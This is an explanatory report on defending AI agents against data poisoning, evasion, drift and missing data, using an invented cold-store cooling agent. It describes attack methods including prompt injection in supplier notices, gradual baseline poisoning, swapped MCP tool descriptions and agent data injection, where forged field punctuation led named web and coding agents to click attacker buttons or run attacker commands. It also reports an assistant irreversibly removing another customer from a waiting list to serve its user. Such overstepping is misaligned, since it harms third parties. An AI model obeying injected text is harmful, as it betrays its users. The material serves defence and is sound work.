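# Protecting AI agents from poisoned, misleading, drifting and missing data

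## Four ways an AI agent's data can go wrong

An AI agent is a computer system that repeatedly reads data, decides what to do and acts, with little human involvement in each step. Some agents run on a large language model, the kind of model behind chatbots, which reads text and picks the next tool to use. Others run on a smaller predictive model that turns measurements into a forecast or a control setting. Both kinds depend on feeds, which are continuing sources of data such as sensor readings, prices, news or messages. An agent with a good model will still act wrongly if its feeds or its own records are wrong.

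An AI agent's data can go wrong in four ways. Someone can corrupt what the agent learns from or remembers (poisoning), or craft an input that misleads it when it makes a decision (evasion). The world can change until old patterns no longer hold (drift), or data can arrive late or stop arriving (missing data). It makes sense to treat the four together because fixing one can expose the agent to another. For instance, the usual remedy for drift is to update the model on recent data, which is what a poisoner tries to corrupt.

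### The cold store

The rest of this report uses one invented example, an agent that controls the cooling of a cold store (a refrigerated warehouse for food). Every 5 minutes the agent reads five temperature sensors. It also reads an electricity price feed, so that it can cool harder when power is cheap, and notices from suppliers about upcoming deliveries. It keeps a memory, a set of records that it writes for itself and consults in later tasks.

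The normal temperature is 4 °C. Each sensor's readings scatter around the true temperature with a standard deviation of 0.3 °C. Stock spoils above 8 °C, and without cooling the room warms by up to 0.1 °C a minute.

At its fastest warming rate, the room takes 40 minutes, or eight rounds of readings, to go from 4 °C to 8 °C, so it warms by at most 0.5 °C between rounds. Noise alone gives the difference between two successive readings of one sensor a standard deviation of 0.3 × √2, or about 0.42 °C, so a single sensor can hardly be used to tell from one round to the next that the cooling has failed. Averaging all five sensors reduces this standard deviation to about 0.19 °C if their errors are independent, which makes a failure much easier to detect unless someone can shift all five readings at once.

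### The agent's loop

A reading starts at a source, here a sensor on the wall, and travels over a transport such as a cable or radio link to a gateway computer, which collects the five readings and passes them on. Software then turns the reading into model input, which may involve converting units or filling gaps. In a language-model agent, the software also pastes the number into a block of text with the electricity price, the latest supplier notice and a few notes from memory. The model produces a decision, such as leaving the compressor off for half an hour, and the control system carries it out. The agent may then save a note in memory or add a line to a log that engineers will later use to retrain the model. Five minutes later, the agent receives a new temperature reading that its own action has affected, and its input may also include the note it saved.

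In *SoK*, a survey of attacks on running agents, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out that a conventional program's outside components are fixed before it starts, so people can inspect them in advance. An agent, however, assembles much of what it relies on while it runs, and its outputs can come back as inputs.

*Agentic AI's OODA Loop Problem* (Schneier and Raghavan, 2025) argues that agents need integrity at every step of their decision-making loop. The loop comes from a model that the US Air Force colonel John Boyd developed for fighter pilots: observe, orient, decide, act, and then start again. An attacker can interfere at every step. Fake sensor signals and crafted inputs corrupt what the agent observes. Poisoned training data corrupts how the agent interprets those observations, possibly months before anyone deploys it. Tampering during later training corrupts the decision, and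 a misleading tool description can turn a sound decision into a harmful action. Each step relies on the one before, so a check at a single point leaves the others open.

They add that a faster loop makes things worse because it leaves less time for verification, and they argue that an agent can be at most two of fast, smart and secure.

The argument is strongest for agents that read the open web, where a text can contain any claim. Physical limits protected Boyd's pilots, as Schneier and Raghavan note, and they partly protect the cold store too, because no attacker can make the room warm faster than 0.1 °C a minute and a five-minute cycle leaves plenty of time for checks. Their remark that reliable systems cannot rest on unreliable foundations is also too strong. A commenter under the essay objected that people routinely build systems more reliable than their parts. Averaging five noisy sensors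 is a small example. Their claim about coverage survives the objection, because five good sensors do nothing to correct a corrupted note in memory.

### From a wrong answer to a wrong action

If a chatbot gives the wrong temperature, the person reading it may well notice, but the cold-store agent acts on the same wrong number and switches the compressor off. In *The AI Agents of Tomorrow Need Data Integrity*, Schneier and Davi Ottenheimer (2025) list a case that predates language-model agents. In 2018, with no attacker involved, faulty sensor data led a Boeing 737 MAX's automated flight-control system to push the nose down repeatedly until the plane crashed.

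The agent can also save an error and later use it as data. Suppose it receives false readings of 3 °C for an hour, leaves the compressor off and writes a note that the room stays cold for an hour without cooling. In that time the room can actually warm from 4 °C to 10 °C. The next time electricity is expensive, the agent retrieves the note and switches the compressor off again, even if all the sensors now work.

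Experiments on agent memory suggest that this worry is realistic. *MemDoctor* (Jiang, Liao and colleagues, 2026) planted single errors in the memory of an assistant that answers questions about long conversations with images. When a plausible wrong value replaced a needed fact, the assistant got 45% of the affected questions wrong, compared with 2% after a control edit that only reordered sentences. At the end of the conversation, 80% of the wrong values were still in memory. In 97% of the wrong answers, the assistant cited the corrupted record as evidence, so checking only that an answer had a source would not have caught the error. The experiment used only questions that the assistant had answered correctly before the edit, so the 45% measures harm to questions that depend on the record, not the overall error rate. The wrong values raised the failure rate by 68 percentage points over the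 control when nothing else in memory supported the right answer, but by only 10 points when another record or an image did.

Agents can also introduce errors into their own data. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) studies agents that derive rules from their own past attempts. A mistaken rule shapes the next attempt, and the agent draws new rules from the record of that attempt, so the mistake can reappear even after someone has deleted the original rule. The paper calls this error reproduction. It also compares agents that used such guidance once and discarded it with agents that kept it. The agents that discarded it did better in all four settings. In ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, they succeeded 54.7% of the time with the model Llama-4-Scout, against 26.7% for agents that kept the guidance. The gap was smaller with the stronger Qwen3-Coder-Next,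 at 96.0% against 92.7%. The evidence for error reproduction is weaker than the evidence from this comparison, because it consists of associations between earlier and later rules.

In an earlier experiment from *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) ran the driving agent AgentDriver with several policies for adding records to memory. Under each policy, it performed worse than a copy whose memory had correct actions in place of its own past ones.

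### What data integrity means

*AI Data Security* (2025), by a group of security agencies led by the US National Security Agency (NSA), defines data integrity as how far people can trust data, given its provenance and lineage and how well it follows the rules about its relations to other data. Provenance is the record of where data came from and what happened to it on the way. For data in motion, the agencies define integrity as the degree to which one can verify that no person or program has changed it unexpectedly.

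Data integrity is the degree to which an agent can trust data to be authentic, unaltered and consistent with what it describes. If a broken sensor sends a reading of 4 °C from a room at 7 °C, the reading is authentic and unaltered when it reaches the model, but it still has poor integrity because it does not match the room's actual temperature.

Security engineers usually treat integrity as separate from availability, which means that data or a service is there when needed. For an agent, a loss of availability can become a loss of integrity, because software often reuses the last reading when a new one fails to arrive. The agent then holds a value that looks current but may be false. Schneier and Ottenheimer trace the 2003 blackout in the United States and Canada, which affected 55 million people, to a control-room process that failed to refresh properly.

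### The four threats

**Poisoning** means corrupting data that an agent learns from, stores or later retrieves, so that its future decisions go wrong. This is broader than some standard definitions. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), reserves the word for attacks during training. It does refer to poisoning a knowledge base, a store of documents from which an agent retrieves passages when it needs them, but classes this with attacks that reach a model through outside text. The broader definition is more practical for someone protecting an agent, because a false training example and a false note in memory are both stored first and cause harm later, and the defender must either keep them out or find them afterwards.

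**Evasion** means crafting a model's current input so that the model misreads it, without changing the model itself. In the classic case, changes to a picture that are too small for a person to see make a model misclassify it. Real attackers often use cruder methods. Vassilev and colleagues describe a commercial detector of fraudulent web pages that marked 4,600 samples as uncertain. Researchers found 100 evasion attempts among them, in which the attackers had mostly cropped, masked or blurred images. In the cold store, evasion includes sending the model false sensor values to distort its current decision. The model reads these values correctly and misjudges the room, but this still counts as evasion because the attacker has changed only the input.

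Poisoning and evasion can overlap. In a backdoor attack, the attacker plants a pattern in the training data and later gives the model an input with the same pattern, which triggers the behaviour they want. This requires control over both the training data and the current input.

**Drift** is change over time in the data, or in the relation between data and outcome, that makes a model less accurate. Let X be the data the agent sees and Y the outcome it tries to predict. Drift can involve a change in the distribution P(X), the relation P(Y | X), or both. A busy summer with the doors often open changes P(X). A worn door seal changes P(Y | X), because the same readings and the same compressor setting now lead to a warmer room half an hour later. If the model already handles busy summers well, the change in P(X) doesn't reduce its accuracy and so does not count as drift here. The cause can be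 as simple as an upstream system switching from miles to kilometres, an example from the NSA sheet. For industrial equipment, *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, written by the Australian cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) with US agencies, lists process models that drift over time among the significant risks.

**Missing data** means values that are absent, late or too old to use, whether by accident or by attack. Data can therefore be missing even when a screen shows a value. How old is too old depends on how fast the measured quantity can change. If a cold store's cooling is off, a temperature reading can be wrong by 0.1 °C for every minute of its age, so a value from 20 minutes ago may be 2 °C too low.

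| Threat | Cause | Moment of effect | Persistence | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | An adversary | Later, when the agent uses what it learned or stored | Until someone removes the record or retrains the model | The model or its stored records |
| Evasion | An adversary | At once, in the current decision | Ends with the input, unless the agent stores it or its result | One input |
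| Drift | No adversary | Often gradual, sometimes sudden, as with a change of units | Until someone updates the model or conditions return to normal | The distribution of the data, or its relation to the outcome |
| Missing data | Accident or adversary | From the first round without a fresh value | Until the feed returns, or longer if a filled-in value enters the records | The presence of a value |

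An evasion attack or a gap in a feed ends quickly only if nothing from it reaches memory or the training log. Otherwise, the false value keeps affecting the agent as poisoned data would.

### False data and hidden instructions

Supplier notices pose a different danger. A notice may contain false data, such as a Friday date for a delivery that will come on Thursday, which misleads the agent if it believes the notice. A notice may also contain an instruction addressed to the agent, such as one to change the temperature setting. This is called prompt injection, and it works when the agent obeys the instruction.

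The software developer Simon Willison identified prompt injection in 2022. It works because a language model receives its owner's instructions and outside text through one channel, with no reliable marker to tell them apart. Schneier and Raghavan think the problem might be unsolvable in today's language models, since an attacker can imitate any marker a designer adds. Vassilev and colleagues list partial defences and suggest that designers build systems assuming an injection may succeed.

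False data and injected instructions need separate defences. An agent that never obeyed outside text would still plan for Friday. Checking every factual claim would not give an agent grounds to reject an order, because an order is neither true nor false. One notice can contain both problems, such as a false report of a sensor fault that makes the instruction beside it look reasonable. A clean result from an injection filter therefore does not show that the facts in the same text are true. The defences in this reference deal mainly with false data, but they also help against injection where they limit which sources an agent reads or what it may do.

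### One falling reading, five explanations

These definitions are harder to apply when all four problems produce the same symptom. Suppose sensor 3's reading falls by 0.1 °C a round for two hours, from 4.0 °C to 1.6 °C, while the other four sensors' readings stay near 4 °C.

- The temperature may really have changed. Someone has moved a stack of pallets, cold air now blows straight at sensor 3, and the reading is correct.
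- It may be evasion. Someone lowers the reading so that the agent will cool less now.
- It may be poisoning. The agent keeps a baseline, a record of normal data with which it compares new data, and updates it from recent readings. Someone moves the reading slowly enough for the baseline to follow, so that a false 1.6 °C will later pass as normal.
- It may be drift. The sensor is ageing and its zero point is sliding.
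- It may be missing data. The sensor has died, and the gateway fills the gap by extending the last trend it saw.

As a rule of thumb, the NSA sheet says that gradual change is more likely to be drift, while abrupt and dramatic change is more likely to be an attack. Drift is a reasonable first guess here, since sensors age everywhere and few people attack cold stores. But the rule is of little use against an adaptive attacker, one who knows the defence and designs the attack around it, because such an attacker can simply take more time and change the data gradually.

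Comparing the sensors helps more. Noise gives the gap between sensor 3 and the average of the other four a standard deviation of about 0.34 °C, so the gap of 1.0 °C after ten rounds is already about three standard deviations. Within an hour, the agent can be fairly sure that something is wrong with sensor 3 or the air around it, but it cannot tell what. Someone has to look outside the data stream to find out. If a thermometer held next to the sensor also shows 1.6 °C, the cold air is real. If it shows 4 °C, a real change is ruled out and the four threats remain possible. Readings that fall without any scatter suggest that software is inventing the values, since a live sensor would show its usual 0.3 °C of noise.

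Distinguishing drift from poisoning matters because their remedies conflict. Drift calls for recalibrating the sensor or updating the baseline, but updating the baseline on poisoned data completes the attack. A false reading is evasion to the extent that it misleads the agent's current decision and poisoning to the extent that the agent learns from it, so the same stream of data can involve both.

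One sensor out of five does limited harm because it lowers the average by only 0.48 °C over the two hours. But if someone at the gateway lowers all five readings by a further 0.1 °C each round, the agent reduces cooling to keep the reported average at 4 °C, and the true temperature rises by 0.1 °C a round. After 40 rounds, or three hours and twenty minutes, the room passes 8 °C. Throughout this time, the reported average stays at about 4 °C and the sensor readings agree with one another.

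No single check catches all of these problems, so defenders use several layers, each meant to catch or limit what the others let through. Some layers establish where data came from, for example with digital signatures that reveal changes made in transit. Others compare measurements with physical limits and with each other, or compare claims in text with independent sources. Still others control what may enter training data, knowledge bases and memory, and drift detectors flag changes in the data or in the model's errors. When the agent cannot trust its inputs or its model, limits restrict what it can do and a fallback, which is a simpler, predetermined way of acting, takes over. In the cold store, the fallback could be an ordinary thermostat with its own probe, wired to the compressor and independent of the gateway.

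## Tracing each input to its source and authenticating it

Whoever protects an agent needs a list of its inputs before adding checks. One way to make the list is to pick a past decision, write down everything the model read to reach it, and trace each item back to the device or person that produced it. The list should include settings, as well as the short tool descriptions that a language model reads to learn what each tool does. *SPA* (2026) points out that a malicious tool description can bias an agent's plan before any tool has returned data.

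*Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026) names the boundaries where content passes between parties that trust each other to different degrees: outside content, retrieved documents, memory from earlier sessions, tools, the software the agent runs on, other agents, and the registries from which developers download components. This list is a useful checklist because input sources are easy to miss. For MCP, the most common standard for connecting agents to tools, NSA's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) recommends keeping an inventory of every deployed agent and tool with its version, and regularly scanning the network for unlisted servers.

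For each input, ask five questions:

- **Who can write to it?** This includes anyone who can change it on the way, and anyone whose text the agent summarises into it.
- **Does the agent store it?** If so, a false value can do harm long after it arrived.
- **How quickly can it cause an action?** The answer limits how long a check may take.
- **Is there an independent second source?** Two sources are independent if no single attacker or fault can change both.
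- **Can the action be undone?** ASD (2026), Australia's signals intelligence agency, describes an AI assistant that took another customer off a gym's waiting list to get its user a place, and could not reverse this.

Here is the list for the cold-store agent.

| Input | Who can write to it | Stored? | Soonest effect | Independent second source | Can the action be undone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
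| Temperature readings | Technicians, and anyone with access to a sensor, a cable or the gateway | Yes, in the log and the baseline | Next round | The fallback thermostat's probe | Yes, until stock spoils |
| Electricity price | The provider, and anyone who controls its server | Yes, in the log | Next round | Prices published by the grid operator | The setting yes, the money spent no |
| Supplier notices | Anyone who can send a message to the address | Often, as a memory note | Hours or days for a delivery date, next round for an injected instruction | The order records, or a call to a known number | Usually |
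| Memory notes | The agent, and indirectly anyone whose data it summarises | Yes | Whenever the agent retrieves them | The sensor log | Deleting a note leaves its past effects in place |
| Training log | The agent, the gateway and the engineers | Yes | Next retraining | Separately stored original readings | Yes, by retraining on an older copy |
| Settings and tool descriptions | Engineers and software suppliers | Yes | Next round | A reviewed copy kept offline | The setting yes, its effects not always |

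The five sensors count as separate sources when the problem is noise or a broken probe, but as a single source when someone tampers with readings at the gateway. The table therefore lists the thermostat's probe as the second source. Memory is also exposed to outside influence, even though only the agent writes to it, because a note that summarises a supplier's message contains some of the supplier's content.

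The answers help to set priorities. Temperature readings come first because a false one can take effect within 5 minutes and spoilage can't be reversed. Supplier notices come next because strangers can write them. The price feed matters less if a separate limit keeps the room cold whatever electricity costs, because a false price would then only waste money.

### Hashes, signatures and replay

Authentication means checking who sent a message and whether anyone has altered it. A message from sensor 3, for example, might contain the sensor's name, a reading of 4.1 °C, the time and a message number.

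The sensor first writes these fields in one fixed format, called canonical encoding. Without it, one program could write 4.1 and another 4.10, and a genuine message would fail the check. *MemLineage* (2026), which describes a system for signing agents' memories, also warns that a loose encoding would let an attacker produce two different records with the same valid signature.

A hash is a short fingerprint computed from the message. The common function SHA-256 turns data of any length into 32 bytes, and changing one digit of the reading changes the hash completely. The receiver recomputes the hash and compares it with the one it was given. This catches accidental damage, but someone at the gateway who changes 7.1 to 4.1 can also compute a new hash to match. The comparison catches an attacker only if the receiver got the correct hash by a route the attacker can't tamper with.

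To stop this, the sensor needs a secret key. With a message authentication code (MAC), the sensor and the receiver share one key. The sensor computes a tag from the key and the message, and the receiver does the same and checks that the tags match. With a digital signature, the sensor signs with a private key that never leaves it, and anyone can verify the signature with the matching public key. A MAC takes less computation, but anyone who can check one can also forge one, so an intruder at a gateway that checks the sensors' MACs can make valid tags for false readings. A gateway that verifies signatures needs only the public keys, which can't be used to create signatures.

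Link encryption such as TLS, which secures websites, protects a message only while it travels between two machines. If one link runs from sensor to gateway and another from gateway to agent, the gateway can view and change every reading. The sensor should therefore sign each reading, and the program that feeds the model should verify the signature.

An attacker without any key can still record genuine messages and send them again. Someone could save this afternoon's signed readings of 4 °C and replay them tonight with the compressor broken. The signatures would all be valid. This is why the signed message includes a time and a number, and why the receiver accepts it only if it passes three checks:

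1. The signature matches the key registered for that sensor.
2. The message number is higher than the last one accepted from that sensor.
3. The timestamp is at most 1 minute old by the receiver's own clock.

The agent needs both the number check and the timestamp check. If an attacker delays every message by an hour but keeps them in order, the numbers still rise as they should, but the agent always gets the temperature from an hour ago, which can be up to 6 °C too low. The timestamp check rejects these old messages and limits the error from delay to 0.1 °C. With timestamps alone, a copy sent within the same minute would pass. A duplicate reading does little harm, but a duplicate of the command "lower the target by 1 °C" would lower it by 2 °C in total. The number check rejects the copy, and gaps in the numbers also reveal lost messages.

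Timestamps work only if the receiver's clock is right, so the clock belongs in the inventory too. A sensor must also keep its message number through a power cut, or the receiver will reject everything the sensor sends after restarting.

Agents that use tools face the same problem with tool messages. MCP leaves authorisation optional, and the NSA notes in its guidance that the protocol has no message integrity check of its own. The agency recommends adding signatures, expiry times and replay protection. *MCPS*, a draft standard by Sharif, would add these by using signed envelopes with a timestamp and a nonce, a value used only once. A receiver has to remember every nonce until the message expires, but with a counter it would have to remember only one number per sender. Under the draft, developers would also sign each tool's full description. This addresses an attack described in the NSA guidance,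 in which a malicious server showed a harmless description when a user installed it and switched to a harmful one after its second use. Comparing the hash of the current description with that of the approved one would have revealed the switch.

### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves that someone with the sensor's private key signed the message and that nobody has altered it since. If the key is still secret, the message came from the sensor.

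A valid signature does not prove that the reading is true. Suppose the room is at 7 °C, but someone has taped an ice pack to sensor 3 or installed altered software on it that subtracts 3 °C, so the sensor signs a reading of 4 °C. The agent accepts this false reading because the signature is valid, the reading is new and the timestamp is right. Likewise, a supplier may sign a notice that gives the wrong delivery date by mistake. The NSA data-security sheet says that content credentials, which are signed records attached to photos and other media, give information about origin, and that this alone cannot establish whether the content is true.

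Signatures still make an attack harder. An intruder at the gateway can delay or drop messages but can no longer lower all five readings together. To falsify all five, someone has to tamper with five sensors or the air around them, or steal five keys. Signatures also narrow an investigation, because if a signed reading is wrong, the fault lies at the sensor and nobody needs to search the cables.

### Provenance records

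A signature covers one message at one moment. A provenance record covers the later steps as well. The data-security sheet, which the NSA wrote with the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and others, gives these recommendations:

- Log the path that data takes through the AI system.
- Sign the original data, and have whoever makes a later change sign the new version.
- Keep the history in a signed ledger that allows only additions.
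- Save a permanently altered item as a new entry, with the change documented.
- Check the database's certificate before each training run, and stop the run if the check fails.

The sheet also recommends quantum-resistant standards for signing training data. A common way to build the ledger is to include the previous entry's hash in each new entry. Changing an old entry then breaks every link after it, so an intruder would have to rewrite every later entry to hide the change.

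An agent's memory needs a more detailed record. Each entry in *MemLineage* has an identifier, the name of its writer, a hash of the original source, a hash of what the model was reading at the time, a trust level from 0 to 3, a timestamp, a nonce and a signature. It also lists its parents, the earlier entries from which the agent derived it. For example, the false note that the cold store stays cold for an hour without cooling would have the readings from that hour as its parents. An engineer who finds that those readings were false can then search for their descendants to find the note and anything the agent later concluded from it.

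Records of tool use need similar care, because a language model can claim to have checked something when it did not. *Epistemic Guard* (2026) addresses this by producing a signed receipt for every tool call. The receipt records the tool's name, its arguments, a hash of its output, whether the call ran and succeeded, and the time. The software offers no way to sign the model's own prose or text from untrusted tools, so neither can pass as a receipt.

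These checks have to run in ordinary software outside the model, and they have to cover every channel through which input reaches it. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) describes a program that checks a message authentication code (MAC) on each memory record and drops any record that fails. Forged content could still reach the model as fake tool output, which the memory check did not cover.

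### Labels that follow the data

A provenance record helps people trace an error afterwards. To help prevent errors, software can label each piece of data, for example as "trusted" or "untrusted", keep the label attached as the agent processes the data, and restrict what untrusted data may affect. Security researchers call this information-flow control. In the cold store, a rule might let a supplier's notice affect when the agent cools the room before a delivery, but never the target temperature. Such a rule can stop false data even when it contains no instruction. *SPA* gives the example of an agent that follows its user's plan exactly but pays an attacker's bank account, because the account number came from untrusted text.

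By the standard rule, a result takes the least trusted label among its inputs. This works well for an average of five readings, because the software can track exactly which values went in. A language model, however, reads the temperatures, the price, a notice and several notes together and produces one decision, and its output doesn't show which inputs mattered.

A cautious system assumes that every input influenced each decision. Once the inputs include one untrusted notice, every decision becomes untrusted, and the system blocks even a routine change of the target temperature. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) calls this label explosion, in which every piece of data carries every label and the labels become useless.

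A less cautious system labels only what it can recognise as copied, so it loses some labels. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways this happens. The model may paraphrase, so that "delivery moved to Thursday" becomes "expect a busy Thursday". Untrusted text may change which tool the agent picks without any of that text appearing in the tool call. Or the agent may save a note on Monday and use it on Friday, when the label was lost at the end of Monday's session.

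The NeuroTaint paper tested detection systems on 400 scenarios across 20 agent frameworks. Half the scenarios were designed so that untrusted data would reach or influence a sensitive action. Fides, an earlier system that treats a path from an untrusted source to a sensitive tool as strong evidence of influence, raised 106 false alarms and missed 92 real cases. It was right in about half the scenarios, little better than chance. NeuroTaint, the paper's own system, raised 16 false alarms and missed 13 real cases. It compares meanings as well as words and keeps labels with stored notes. To detect hidden influence, it replaces the suspect text with neutral text and asks a language model whether the agent would still have acted the same way.

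The gap probably overstates NeuroTaint's advantage, because its team designed the test around the three kinds of flow that NeuroTaint is built to detect. On two older benchmarks, which count unsafe actions of any kind, the two systems scored almost the same. NeuroTaint adds only about a quarter of a second per run, but it analyzes logs after the agent has acted, so it can't stop the compressor from switching off. In the cold store, it would suit a nightly check of new memory notes.

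Designers can limit how far labels spread by splitting the work between agents. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated thousands of tasks in which labels could only accumulate. When five agents shared a 20-call task in which four calls introduced labels, the share of tool calls that ended up labelled was about 5 percentage points higher if everything went through a central agent than if the agents were linked directly. Giving the sensitive tools to particular agents reduced the spread, and so did adding agents, though the number of connections to monitor could then grow with the square of the number of agents. No arrangement stopped the spread entirely. The simulation involved no language model and used the share of labelled calls as a stand-in for lost usefulness, so the percentages don't translate directly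 into failed tasks.

The remaining option is to allow controlled exceptions. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes endorsement, in which a system treats selected untrusted data as trusted for one defined purpose. *CONTINUITY* (2026) ties each exception to an exact value, a task, a tool and an expiry time, so approving one value does not approve another. For the cold store, one agent could read the notices and pass on only a delivery date. Ordinary software would release the date to the agent that controls the compressor only after checking that the supplier has an open order and that the date falls within the next two weeks. The date might still be false, but the harm it could do would be limited.

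### Agent data injection

Even when software has verified a sender's name, the model may misread who sent what. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, July 2026) describes an attack that exploits this. An agent's data includes facts that its software supplies, such as a sender's name or a button's identifier, and text that strangers supply, such as the body of an email. Both reach the model in one block of text, with punctuation marking where each field begins and ends. If an attacker imitates this punctuation in the body of an email, the model may read part of that body as a second email from a different sender.

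In both ordinary prompt injection and agent data injection, the attacker's text always arrives in the untrusted data. In ordinary prompt injection, the model behaves as if that text were part of its instructions. In agent data injection, it behaves as if the text were part of its trusted data, and the agent keeps working on its user's task but uses the attacker's information.

The attack would fail against a conventional program, which accepts only exact punctuation and treats everything else as plain text. Language models also accept approximations, so the attack often worked even when the software had marked the attacker's punctuation as plain text or the attacker had used the wrong characters altogether.

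The team used a planted product review to make three web agents (Claude in Chrome, Google's Antigravity and Nanobrowser) click a button of the attacker's choice, such as "Buy Now". A comment with a forged author line, which looked like advice from a project's maintainer, got three coding agents (Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Gemini CLI) to run the attacker's command. Forged tool records also led the coding agents to conclude that they had already reviewed a piece of malicious code. Several of these products ask the user for approval before acting, but the requests either gave no details or repeated the agent's mistaken reasoning. ChatGPT Atlas resisted the button attack because it gives page elements random identifiers that the attacker could not predict.

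In tests without a defence, six models accepted forged fields in 31% to 43% of attempts on structured records and 33% to 100% on web pages. All six date from 2025, and newer models may do better or worse. The team then ran 108 such attacks on an agent using GPT-5.2 in a simulated office with email, banking and other tools, and compared seven kinds of defence, one of them in two versions.

| Defence | How it works | Attack success rate |
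|---|---|---|
| None | | 49.1% |
| Llama Prompt Guard 2 | Scans inputs for injected instructions | 50.0% |
| AlignmentCheck | Checks whether actions fit the user's request | 45.4% |
| IsolateGPT | Fixes a plan before reading outside data | 40.7% |
| Random field names | Adds an unpredictable code to each field's name | 28.7% |
| CaMeL, no policies | Keeps untrusted text away from the model that chooses actions | 25.0% |
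| CaMeL, normal | Adds labels and rules on where data may go | 23.1% |
| Progent | Restricts tool calls with rules | 22.2% |
| CaMeL, strict | Also labels indirect influence | 0% |

Ordinary prompt injection succeeded in less than 1% of attempts on the same agent, with or without these defences. The input scanner missed all 108 data attacks, as one would expect, since those attacks contain no instructions to detect.

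Strict label tracking stopped every attack, but the agent completed only 36.5% of its normal tasks, down from 86.5%. The normal version of CaMeL was much less secure, partly because a software bug dropped labels when a model extracted values from text. The agent completed 83.3% of normal tasks with random field names and 81.4% with Progent. Random field names failed mainly when the attacker added a fake item to a list that the agent processed as a whole, such as a false payment among payments it was adding up. Stripping punctuation from untrusted text worked well in the tests on models alone, but it was impractical because it also destroyed web links and file paths.

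Choi and colleagues conclude that agents need to separate trusted from untrusted data, as well as instructions from data. They suggest random markers as a light defence and label tracking as a stronger one, though label tracking needs precise rules that are hard to write. Choi told The Hacker News in July that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had confirmed that the attack works, but that the team had not heard of any fix. At the time, there were no public reports of anyone using the attack outside research.

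For the cold store, the result of a signature check should therefore stay in ordinary software. Suppose a small supplier sends a properly signed notice whose text imitates a second notice, apparently from the warehouse's owner. The model reads two messages, although the software has verified only one. If the software decides what a notice may change based on the verified sender, the forged name has no effect. Signed receipts would help in the same way against forged tool records, as long as a program checks for the receipt before allowing the action.

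### Costs, and sources that cannot sign

Signing messages takes few resources. Five sensors reporting every 5 minutes send 1,440 messages a day, and a 64-byte signature on each adds about 92 kilobytes a day in total. Managing the keys is more work. Someone has to install a key in every sensor, issue a new one when a sensor is replaced, and revoke any key that leaks. Old sensors may be unable to sign, but a small device beside each one can sign for it, leaving only the short cable between them unprotected.

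Authentication also creates new ways to lose good data. If a clock runs 2 minutes slow or a key expires over a weekend, the agent rejects genuine readings and has to work without them. If an operator then switches off the check, the protection is gone, so the agent needs a fallback for rejected data before anyone turns on signature checks.

Defences inside the language model's part of the system take more time and computation. Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues (2025) found in *A Survey on Agentic Security* that stronger protection consistently requires more of both. The evidence for many defences is also limited. Truong-Le and colleagues collected 660 pairings of an attack with a safeguard, of which researchers had directly tested only 278.

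Some sources can't be usefully authenticated, and the open web is the largest. An encrypted connection shows which site a page came from, but anyone can run a site, and sites change hands. The NSA sheet describes public training datasets made up of links to pages and images. Some of the linked domains have expired, and an attacker can buy enough of them to poison a dataset for as little as $60. If the dataset's curator recorded a hash of every item at the start, users can detect and discard whatever has changed. Data collected by crawling the web has no approved original to hash, and legitimate pages change all the time, so a change doesn't indicate tampering. The sheet suggests trusting such data only when many separate sites agree, and advises organisations that can't check it properly not to use it.

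The cold-store agent does not need to read the open web, so the simplest protection is to give it no access. Its supplier notices are harder to authenticate. A large supplier may agree to sign its messages, but a small farm will probably keep sending plain email. The agent should treat the sender's name on such an email as unverified, like the rest of its contents.

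## Checking measurements that may have been altered to mislead the model

A valid signature does not prove that a reading is true, so the agent has to check the values too. Crude forgeries are fairly easy to catch, but some models make serious errors after changes much smaller than ordinary sensor noise.

### How small changes add up

Suppose the cold-store agent forecasts the temperature with a linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. The model's 100 inputs are the last 20 readings from each of the five sensors. Each weight is either 0.2 or -0.2, with both signs present because estimating a trend requires comparing newer readings with older ones.

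An attacker can lower the forecast by subtracting 0.05 °C from every reading with a positive weight and adding 0.05 °C to every reading with a negative one. Each change lowers the forecast by 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01 °C, so all 100 together lower it by 1.0 °C. If the attacker chose the signs at random, most of the changes would cancel out, and the forecast would typically shift by only 0.01 × √100 = 0.1 °C. The sensors' own noise is six times as large as these changes, but it typically moves the forecast by only 0.6 °C.

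*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses a linear model to explain why neural networks misread slightly altered pictures. If the model has n inputs with weights of average size m, shifting each input by ε in the worst direction moves the output by ε × m × n, so the total effect of these small changes grows with the number of inputs. Neural networks are not linear, but over small changes they behave enough like linear models for the same attack to work. The attacker calculates whether raising or lowering each input would increase the model's error, then shifts every input by ε in the direction that increases it. On handwritten digits, this attack made one network misread 89.4% of the altered images.

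The method also works on sensor data. *Crafting Adversarial Examples for Deep Learning Based Prognostics (Extended Version)* (2020) applied it to three neural networks that predict how long an aircraft engine will last. The networks' typical errors roughly tripled, growing by 194% to 234%.

This kind of attack requires access to many inputs. If every sensor signs its readings, someone who controls one sensor can alter only 20 of the 100 inputs, which shifts the forecast by 0.2 °C. The attacker also has to know roughly how the model responds, but keeping the model secret gives limited protection because Goodfellow and colleagues found that changes computed for one network often caused errors in another.

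### Range and rate limits

A range limit is the simplest check. U.S. IOOS's *Manual for Real-Time Quality Control of In-situ Temperature and Salinity Data* (2016), a guide for ocean-monitoring stations, uses two ranges. A value fails the test if the sensor cannot physically produce it. A value outside a narrower range, which the operator chooses and can adjust by season, is labelled "suspect or of high interest". For the cold store, the narrower range might run from 1 °C to 7 °C. The agent should not automatically discard values outside it, because a reading of 9 °C may be forged or may indicate a real emergency.

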